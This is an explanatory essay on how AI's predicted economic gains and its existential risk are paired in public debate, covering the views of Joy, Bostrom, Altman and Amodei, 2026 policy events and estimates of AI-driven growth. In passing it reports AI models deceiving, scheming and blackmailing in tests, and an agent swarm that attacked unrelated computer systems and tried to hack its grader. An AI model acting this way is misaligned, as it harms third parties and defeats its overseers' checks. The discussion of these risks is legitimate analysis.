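# Economic Gains and Existential Risk in the Public Debate about AI

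## The two claims and how they came to be paired

Many people predict both that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring enormous economic gains and that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Technologists and philosophers have made both claims together since at least 2000. The pairing reached a much wider public in 2023, when the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

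In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) stated the two claims about as exactly as anyone has. He wrote that AI could raise living standards by more than electricity or the internet did, and that it could pose greater risks than nuclear weapons do. He added that the two possibilities are correlated, since AI seems most likely to be dangerous if it is powerful enough to transform living standards. Jones also wrote that recent advances "will surely raise living standards" in the coming years, but that is a forecast of fairly ordinary gains. He used "could" for both the extraordinary gains and the catastrophe, so a person can accept both claims and still think both outcomes unlikely.

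### What the terms mean

Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future prospects. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have qualified. A smaller exchange between India and Pakistan would not, however terrible for the cities attacked, because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. The inclusion of lost potential is important for AI because people could survive, even in comfort, and have no say in what happens to them or their descendants. If they could never get that say back, the loss would be existential even though nobody had died.

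*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Corporations do not qualify either. They can do things no individual could, but they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect, and in many fields they do worse than one person would.

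Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. In Bostrom's 2002 example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It converts the whole solar system into a computer to work out the answer, killing the person who asked. The harm occurs without malice, because the people who gave the instruction left out everything else they cared about and the system was powerful enough to make that omission deadly.

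The term "transformative AI" describes a system's effects and doesn't specify how intelligent the system is. Holden Karnofsky introduced it in 2016 in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, written for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. It covers AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser complained that most readers took it for something like the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk, which is a lower bar. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

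Economists have since taken up the term. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) uses Karnofsky's definition but adds the condition that the transition takes much less time than the earlier ones. For a concrete case, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, borrowed the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They meant millions of systems, each at least as capable as the world's brightest people in virtually every field and working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. In September 2025 they asked the economists at a conference to assume that such systems exist and work out what follows.

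Much of the optimistic case below concerns growth rates, and differences between them are easy to underrate. An economy that grows at a rate g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 35 years at 2% (0.693 / 0.0198) and about 7 years at 10% (0.693 / 0.0953). Over 40 years, an economy growing at 2% slightly more than doubles, while one growing at 10% grows about 45-fold (Jones gets 55-fold by compounding continuously instead of once a year). American income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for a century and a half, and Jones puts the total rise since 1870 at about 18-fold. At 10% a year, the same rise would take about 30 years.

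Explosive growth is economic growth many times faster than today's. Some people use the phrase for rates as low as about 10% a year, but Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, set the threshold at 30%, a rate at which the world economy would double in under three years. They also required output to exceed its highest previous level by that margin, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. If world output fell from 100 to 60 and then recovered to 90, it would have grown by 50% but would still be below its old peak. They cite an estimate above this threshold from the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2001 modelled growth rising from 4.3% a year to about 40% once machines did most jobs. Economists also discuss a limiting case, the singularity, in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

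### Economic harm is a different thing

People often use "AI risk" for everything bad that AI might do, from lost jobs to extinction. Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). A global recession, even a major one, is global in scope but "endurable", so it is not an existential risk. Mass unemployment and a steep rise in inequality would normally count as endurable too. Bostrom added that an endurable risk may still be serious and unacceptable, as a decade-long Nazi-style regime would be.

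Economists who study AI now tend to separate its economic harms from its safety risks. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists income distribution and safety risks as separate items among its nine "Grand Challenges". The distinction is practical. If AI makes a country much richer but puts many people out of work, the government can in principle tax the winners and pay the losers. No such transfer is possible after human extinction. A politician who says the risks of AI are worth running could mean either kind of risk, and would need a quite different argument for each.

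Economic harm can turn into existential risk if it is severe enough and nobody can reverse it, though job loss as such is not a mild version of extinction. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a completely free market in which robot industries compete for matter, energy and space, bidding up prices until human beings can no longer afford to live. In this scenario, economic harm leads to extinction without weapons or a rebellion. Moravec thought that governments could delay this outcome, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output.

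### From Joy's essay to the statements of 2023

Moravec's scenario reached many readers through Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, who quoted it in the magazine Wired in April 2000. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) discussed AI as part of robotics, alongside genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Joy thought that computers might match the power of the human brain by about 2030, and that it would be a small step from one intelligent robot to a species of them. He wrote that these technologies offered "untold promise", including cures for most diseases and much longer lives. He saw the danger in self-replication, because a robot that copies itself can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

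The essay is an ancestor of the present debate because of the role it gives to money. Governments had built the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons of the twentieth century, largely in their own laboratories, but companies were building the new technologies for profit, and Joy saw "great financial rewards and global competition" driving the work despite the danger. In this account, the gains help to explain the risk because they are the reason nobody stops. Joy's remedy was relinquishment, which meant giving up certain lines of research altogether, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

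John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that people had heard such predictions before. In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home, pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse, and each side waited for "nirvana, or Armageddon" to prove it right. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty about how a technology will turn out, but it is a weaker argument against a claim about risk. The absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence that one was never likely, and if one had happened, there might have been no survivors to learn from it.

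Bostrom's 2002 paper, published two years after Joy's essay, listed ways humanity could end suddenly, ranked very roughly by likelihood. A "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. His 2003 paper also discussed the benefits. A superintelligence could help to end disease, poverty and environmental destruction, and could give people indefinite lifespans. But if its makers got its goals wrong, it might convert the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

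Joy and Bostrom agreed that the gains could be vast and that extinction was possible, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions. Bostrom reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that risk anyway. But he thought people could influence the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If advanced nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both it and superintelligence, whereas if superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help with nanotechnology. Bostrom therefore concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". His argument assumes that stopping is not a real option, and Joy rejected that assumption.

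Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the warning to readers well beyond specialists. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the book argued that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, and became a bestseller. Sam Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator and later chief executive of OpenAI, admired it.

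Altman gave the best-known version of the pairing in June 2015, at a conference that Airbnb had organized. *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (Weinberger, 2015), published the same day, quotes him as saying that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that great companies would appear before then. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, gives a longer wording, in which the end of the world is "probably, most likely, sort of" coming and the great companies are "created with serious machine learning". The longer version sounds more like unedited speech. *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*, from Tom's Guide, notes that many people now repeat only the part about the end of the world.

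Altman's other statements that year strongly suggest that the remark was serious, at least the part about danger. On the same stage, he said that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. He also explained the worry at length in two 2015 blog posts, which a LessWrong user copied in full in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. In them, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and asked governments to regulate it. He argued that such a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone, just as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands without wishing the bacteria ill. He saw an "obvious upside case", in which the machine solved many of humanity's serious problems, but thought this was "not the default case". At the end of the posts, Altman thanked several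 people for reading drafts, including Amodei and Karnofsky, which gives some idea of how small the circle was.

Altman's sentence also differs from Jones's formulation because it describes a sequence, in which the companies come first and the world ends later, rather than a gamble in which AI may bring riches or ruin.

The warnings became front-page news in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter raised economic harm and existential risk together, asking in consecutive sentences whether we should "automate away all the jobs" and whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us. It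 also said that humanity could have a "flourishing future" with AI and enjoy a long "AI summer" of rewards from existing systems if it did not rush into building stronger ones.

The second document, a single sentence, came on 30 May. Its signers wanted the whole world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority of the same kind as pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. No leader of Meta signed. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signers.

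Unlike the March letter, the sentence does not mention jobs or a flourishing future, and it does not commit its signatories to a pause. The economic claim became paired with it because the signatories included executives whose companies were selling AI on its promise, even as they warned that the same technology might kill everyone.

### What to ask of someone who makes both claims

Company leaders have kept making both claims since 2024, and a listener can ask any of them three questions. The first is whether the two claims are consistent. Jones's version looks coherent, since one powerful technology could lead to either outcome. A speaker who confidently expects decades of abundance but also thinks extinction is likely within a few years has more to explain.

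Joy and Bostrom both paired the two claims, but Joy wanted to abandon the research and Bostrom wanted to speed it up with care. A listener can therefore learn very little from the pair alone about how a speaker weighs the gains against the risk. The listener also needs to know how large a risk the speaker would accept, for what gain, and what the speaker thinks would happen if the work stopped.

Joy complained in 2000, "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers." By 2023 the people publicizing them included the heads of companies that sold the technology, and some critics now call the warnings a form of advertising. A commercial motive would be a good reason to look for evidence from people who do not share it, but it would not show whether the warnings are true.

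## How company leaders, governments and journalists combine the claims

People who make both claims about AI usually connect them in one of four ways. Some say the gains will come if we avoid disaster. Others say we must build AI before somebody worse does, or that the gains are worth the risk. Still others keep one claim and dismiss the other. Each approach supports a different policy, even when the speakers agree about how powerful AI will become.

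### Condition, race, trade and rejection

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes a good future "if everything goes right". He wrote that he concentrates on the risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and that future. This is the plainest form of the claim that AI's benefits depend on avoiding disaster. It is hard to disagree with because it leaves open how likely disaster is, so someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both accept it. It gives them both a reason to work on safety, but it doesn't settle whether they should build the technology.

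In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". For this race argument to justify building, the rivals' AI must also be worse for the world, and joining the race must not make everyone hurry. If the main danger is misalignment, the builder's nationality may matter little, since a system that nobody controls is no safer for having come from a democracy. Amodei's reply is that the democracies can use a lead to build more carefully. He wanted them to gain a few years by denying advanced chips to China and other autocracies. He also conceded, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

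In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued for accepting a risk of catastrophe in exchange for the possible benefits of superintelligence. He compared building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day and which an aligned superintelligence might cure. Bostrom counted only the interests of people now alive, and on some of his assumptions an immediate launch is the best choice even with a 95% chance of ending in catastrophe. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, quoted and attacked the paper in *Full speed ahead!*. He objected that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and proposed that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. I think this objection identifies the weak point of the surgery comparison, because a patient accepts a risk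 to his own life, whereas the builders of superintelligence would be accepting it for everybody, including people who would refuse.

Amodei dislikes the trade too, for a different reason. In the November essay he argued that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, and so rejected the idea that development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He is right that the risk shouldn't be treated as fixed, but he also accepts that it will never be zero, so somebody will still have to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to take.

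Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, avoids weighing the gains against the risk by calling the extinction warning nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). One argument for dismissing the danger, which Amodei attributes to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is that AI systems trained to follow instructions have no more reason to turn murderous than a robot vacuum cleaner does. Amodei answers that the training does not work that reliably, and that AI models have already deceived, schemed and blackmailed in tests. Those tests don't establish that extinction is likely, but they make it hard to claim that unintended behaviour has no possible source.

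### Amodei's essays on benefits and on dangers

Amodei's two long essays are best read together, since one describes the dangers of AI and the other what could follow once they have passed. Both assume the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI", which he likens to a country of geniuses in a data center, an image economists later borrowed. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026, and he asked what it might achieve in the five to ten years after its arrival.

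Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, makes his boldest predictions about medicine. He reasons that a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and gives the gene-editing tool CRISPR as an example. Biologists had known about the bacterial mechanism behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Often the same few researchers make several of these discoveries. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent limits progress, and that millions of AI researchers could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He doubts that they could do a century's work in a single year, because cells take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. He therefore estimates that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

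From this he derives a list: treatment or prevention of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a lifespan of about 150 years. He reasons that because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, another century's worth of progress might double it again. This step looks weakest to me, because much of the earlier rise came from saving children, as Amodei acknowledges, while the next doubling would require doctors to slow aging. He says the list "is not based on any rigorous methodology".

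He was more guarded about economic growth, because people and institutions can slow an economy in ways that intelligence cannot easily overcome. The essay's best-known growth figure, 20% a year, is his "dream scenario" for the developing world only. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He wrote that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. At 20% a year, his starting figure of $2,000 per person would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income per person was roughly $13,000, so his claim holds only if the growth lasts about ten years.

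In January 2026, Amodei described the figure more broadly than he had in 2024. He wrote that the earlier essay had suggested "a 10–20% sustained annual GDP growth rate may be possible", without mentioning that he had applied the figure to poor countries and called it a dream. Accounts that present 10 to 20% growth as his 2024 forecast for the whole economy are repeating this later summary.

The January essay asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser in about 2027, when a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appears. Amodei lists five worries:

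1. The country might have hostile aims of its own, which is the problem of misalignment.
2. It might obey anyone, including terrorists who want to kill on a huge scale.
3. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power.
4. It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of wealth.
5. It might change the world so quickly that something breaks which nobody had thought to protect.

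The fourth worry is an economic harm that would normally be endurable on its own. Amodei repeats a 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, even while it speeds up growth. But he also describes how the harm could become permanent. Democracy rests partly on the economy needing ordinary people, and if it stops needing them, they may lose their power over the government as well as their wages.

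Amodei attaches no number to extinction in the essay. He thinks "our odds are good" if people act decisively, and he denies that catastrophe is inevitable or even probable from first principles. He objects to the argument that an AI trained to pursue many goals will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and will then seek power over humans. In his view, this argument assumes a machine obsessed with a single narrow goal, whereas real models absorb a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. Such a model could still be dangerous if, for example, it concluded that it was playing a video game in which the aim is to eliminate every other player.

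Haggstrom complains that Amodei relies on his years of experience with AI systems instead of explaining why that experience is reassuring. The complaint is slightly too strong, since Amodei does cite his company's research on the personalities of models. Still, research on present models is limited evidence about the behavior of much more capable ones.

Amodei's 2024 essay on AI's benefits and his 2026 essay on its risks each mention the other subject on the first page. The 2024 essay opens by denying that Amodei's interest in risk makes him a "doomer". The 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a sequel, opens by recalling the earlier one as the dream of a civilization that had reached adulthood. In 2024 Amodei explained that Anthropic said little about benefits because market forces would deliver many of them anyway, while the risks depended on what people did. In 2026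 he treated the same market forces as an obstacle to restraint, writing that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very hard to restrain it. Bill Joy had argued much the same in 2000. Amodei says in a footnote that he read Joy's essay when it came out and that it affected him profoundly, though he rejects Joy's call for relinquishment as too pessimistic.

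### Altman and Hassabis

Sam Altman's tone has varied more. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* described a fairly smooth path to abundance and proposed first solving alignment (that is, preventing misalignment), then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. This plan again makes the benefits conditional on solving alignment, but it is much more optimistic than his 2015 view that the good outcome was not the default. By early September 2026 his tone had darkened again. According to the summary of Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he and other OpenAI leaders described AI as speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase.

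Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told The Guardian in August 2025 that the change from AI could be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and perhaps ten times faster. In a podcast interview the month before, he declined to give a probability of catastrophe but said it was above zero and probably not negligible. He and Altman accept both claims, as their signatures on the 2023 extinction statement suggest, but neither put a figure on the danger in these remarks. Somebody much less famous gave the figure that spread around the world in September 2026.

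### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned on Tuesday 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. That night he wrote on X that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that this might happen before the end of the decade. He accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under but did not call it fake, a distinction that many summaries left out.

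Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with much of this while staying in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He thought the company was trying its best but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Axios printed all three statements. A few days later, Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), from the Associated Press, attributed the 10% estimate to Coxon, but in the posts Axios quoted it is Hubinger's. He gave it as his own view ("I personally think"), so it is a mistake to report it as Anthropic's.

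At 10:01 a.m. Eastern time the next morning, Wednesday 9 September, Elon Musk posted that AI and robots would "more than double the global economy in less than 10 years". Doubling in ten years takes average growth of about 7.2% a year, which is more than twice the world economy's usual pace of around 3% but short of what economists call explosive growth. Coxon's warning from inside Anthropic was already most of a day old, so Musk's forecast can't have provoked it. Phillips (2026), in *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy*, writes that the warning came two hours after the forecast, but that was a CNBC segment about the warning.

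Musk's post makes only the hopeful claim, but he was not rejecting the claim about existential risk. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that within about a week he had responded favourably to a proposal to slow AI development, so the post alone is poor evidence of his views on risk.

Investors hardly reacted. Phillips, who writes for an investment site and says he has owned Nvidia shares for over 15 years, reported that the stock slipped 1.4% and remained 29% up on the year. Early that afternoon the investor Chamath Palihapitiya advised everyone to "calm down and carry on". The small fall doesn't show how likely investors think extinction is. A 1.4% drop is ordinary for such a volatile share, and a trader who was certain that the world would end could not collect on the bet. We might learn something about the risk of regulation from share prices, but one stock's movement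 in an afternoon is too little evidence.

The public response was far larger. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by Wednesday, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and over 150 million by Thursday, according to Fortune (2026). The Fortune article began, "Another day, another doomsday AI post". A second Fortune article (2026) noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, but that this post reached more people and the public was readier to listen. The writer Cal Newport was angrier, and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Axios' editors called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore people who could see models that the public could not.

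On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to slow down. In January he had written that the idea of "even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he moved closer to calling for a slowdown in June, when he argued that governments should be able to block dangerous AI. In September he gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the startup Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

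His plan has three steps, of which Anthropic committed itself only to the first:

- Outside evaluators get employee-like access to each leading AI company and check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

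Amodei insisted that pacing is different from halting. He still thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. In his view, an extra year or two would be useful now that models misbehave in ways worth studying. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't address the other half of the January argument, that China would not stop. On that point, the September essay proposes only an attempt at coordination, which it describes as "possible".

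The danger Amodei described was also more specific than the headlines. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a terrible economic harm but not extinction, although he expected the possible damage to keep growing as the systems became more capable. Three days later, Euronews nevertheless introduced him as the man who warns that AI could wipe out humanity. He had said so elsewhere, but a reader could easily have mistaken the September forecast for a prediction of human extinction within a year.

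Altman responded favourably, as Musk had. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself, and why the company then winning the race should set its speed. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public at the time. (Whether the warnings amount to a sales pitch is a separate argument, taken up later.)

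### How governments shifted the balance

Governments first formally combined the claims in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed at a summit in England in November 2023. It opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and then describes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It also makes the gains conditional on safety. The declaration doesn't mention extinction, and its broad wording is probably one reason so many rivals could sign it.

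The American vice president, J.D. Vance, broke with that balance at the next Paris summit, in February 2025. He told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing over safety would not win the future. He used the race to justify shifting his government's emphasis toward opportunity, but added that this did not mean dropping all safety concerns. Amodei saw the same shift more widely, writing in January 2026 that "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions".

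That position changed only a little in September. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development but accepted that some regulation was necessary (Veiga). On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an accord on "super intelligence" with six technology companies. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

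The race argument depends on what China would do. Its leader, Xi Jinping, warned in July 2026 that AI must not evade human control. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that by early October Trump was turning down such calls, despite the progress at his summit with Xi. But in his November essay, Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline on which the two countries would report AI incidents to each other. A hotline would be useful after an incident, but it would not slow either country down beforehand, so the reason for racing would remain.

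That autumn, other governments began to give the warning more weight again. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limit on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He feared that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, but he also wanted the agreement to cover beneficial uses.

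These texts have firmer language about control than the Bletchley Declaration and far fewer signatories. Major powers are more willing to agree that AI is both promising and dangerous than to accept a rule that might cause one of them to lose the lead.

### What journalists join, and what nobody has counted

Journalists often combine the claims themselves by putting one person's hope next to another person's fear. Phillips did this with Musk and Hubinger, which makes the industry seem to contradict itself. Journalists also sort people into camps. Under the Euronews headline "Doomers vs boosters", Amodei represents the warning and Huang represents its dismissal. But Amodei's September essay begins with the hope that AI will cure most major diseases in five to ten years, so he belongs in both camps, as do many of the people this debate is about.

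*AI has an awful image problem*, a Financial Times column carried by the Irish Times, blames some of the public's distrust on the industry's "mixed messaging". It says executives promise radical abundance and then warn of lost jobs, cyberattacks, biological threats and existential risk. This is one columnist's impression, and no published study appears to have checked it by counting how often news stories report promises of great economic gains, warnings of extinction, or both.

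The closest existing study, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), covers New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz had crowd workers label the paragraphs about AI for optimism, pessimism and particular hopes and fears. The coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI had grown in the later years. The data end more than six years before the statements of 2023, and separate counts of hopes and fears don't show how often the two appear in the same story. A new study would also have to count job losses and extinction separately, unlike the column's list of warnings, which combines them.

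## How large the promised economic gains are

Forecasts of what AI will add to the economy range from about 1% more output over ten years to a doubling of output every year. The low figures come from economists who estimate how much AI can save on work people already do. The high figures come from models in which machines replace both workers and researchers, and from AI company staff who expect something similar soon. Most answers in surveys of experts are much closer to the low end.

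### Adding up savings task by task

The best-known low figure is the work of Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, based it on a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings on single tasks to the productivity of a whole economy. If a task accounts for 1% of all costs and a new tool makes it 10% cheaper, the economy becomes about 0.1% more productive. A forecast therefore needs only the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects and the average saving on them. Acemoglu, whose paper first circulated in 2024, split each of these in two. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the four resulting numbers:

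- Tasks that AI could affect make up 20% of GDP.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- AI cuts labor costs on them by 27%.
- Labor accounts for 53.5% of what such tasks cost.

The first two numbers multiply to 4.6%, the share of the economy where firms actually use AI. The last two multiply to 14.4%, the saving on each task there. Together they give a 0.66% gain over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year, in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. In an American economy of about $30 trillion, that is roughly $200 billion a year by the end of the decade.

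GDP should rise more than productivity does, because firms invest more when their investments pay better. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise GDP by a total of 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, put the gain closer to 1% and contrasted it with Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 7% rise in global GDP.

Acemoglu suspected that even 0.66% was too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while many others depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Allowing for this, he put the productivity gain below 0.55%. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that the estimate was about ten times too low. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he noted that an early version of Acemoglu's paper had a gain of 0.71% over the decade, and said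 that 0.71 percentage points, apparently per year, would have been plausible.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula and got almost exactly Cowen's figure. They assumed that AI could affect 60% of the economy, that firms would profit from using it on half of that, that it would save 40%, and that labor's share was 57%. The product is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. Most of the tenfold gap comes from the first two numbers. So the dispute is mainly about how much work AI can do and how soon firms will find it worth paying for, and much less about how much it saves them.

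Both of those numbers depend on how good AI is, and AI has improved a great deal. Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure comes from ratings of what GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do with some added software. In 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues used a similar formula with three sets of inputs. According to MIT Stone Center, they got productivity gains by 2030 of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. In the last case, AI affects half of all tasks and handles 60% of the work in them. Acemoglu's figure is a sensible estimate of what AI of roughly the 2023 kind would save once firms had adopted it, but it is poor evidence about what much stronger systems would do.

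National statistics are so far consistent with the small effect Acemoglu predicts. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* reports that in March 2026 Goldman Sachs still found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy. It did find gains of around 30% in coding and customer service, about the saving Acemoglu had assumed. But fewer than 20% of American workplaces were using AI at all, so the data are also consistent with a large effect that has hardly begun.

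The method also counts only savings on existing tasks, and better inputs cannot fix this. If AI invents a new drug or speeds up physics, the formula does not count the result. Aghion and Bunel themselves thought the gains would probably be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas.

### How growth could explode, and what could stop it

In ordinary growth models, an economy cannot grow very fast just by adding machines, because it runs short of people to operate them. A tenth lathe is of little use in a workshop with five workers. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. If AI and robots can do the workers' jobs, the problem disappears, because adding machines also adds labor. Suppose $100 of such machines produces $40 of output a year, and their owners reinvest half of it in more machines. The stock of machines and their output then grow by 20% a year, minus the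 share of machines that wears out.

That is fast but steady growth. For growth to keep accelerating, machines have to do the research as well. A bigger economy can then run more artificial researchers, who make the machines more productive, which makes the economy bigger again. The growth rate is g = cYᵇ, where Y is output, c is a constant, and b measures how strongly the size of the economy feeds back into its growth. If b is zero, every doubling of output takes equally long. If b is positive, each doubling is 2ᵇ times faster than the last. With b = 1 and a first doubling that takes 20 years, the next ones take 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on. These times add up to 40 years, by which point output would become infinite. Growth economists call this a singularity. A real economy would hit some physical limit first, but it could become enormously richer before it did.

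Nobody knows whether b would be positive. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that researchers in many fields had become less productive over time, probably because the easier ideas are found first. Artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, and their numbers would have to grow quickly enough to overcome it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) surveys this literature and concludes that explosive growth from automating AI research would require demanding conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu gave explosive growth by 2100 roughly even odds if somebody builds AI that can broadly replace human labor.

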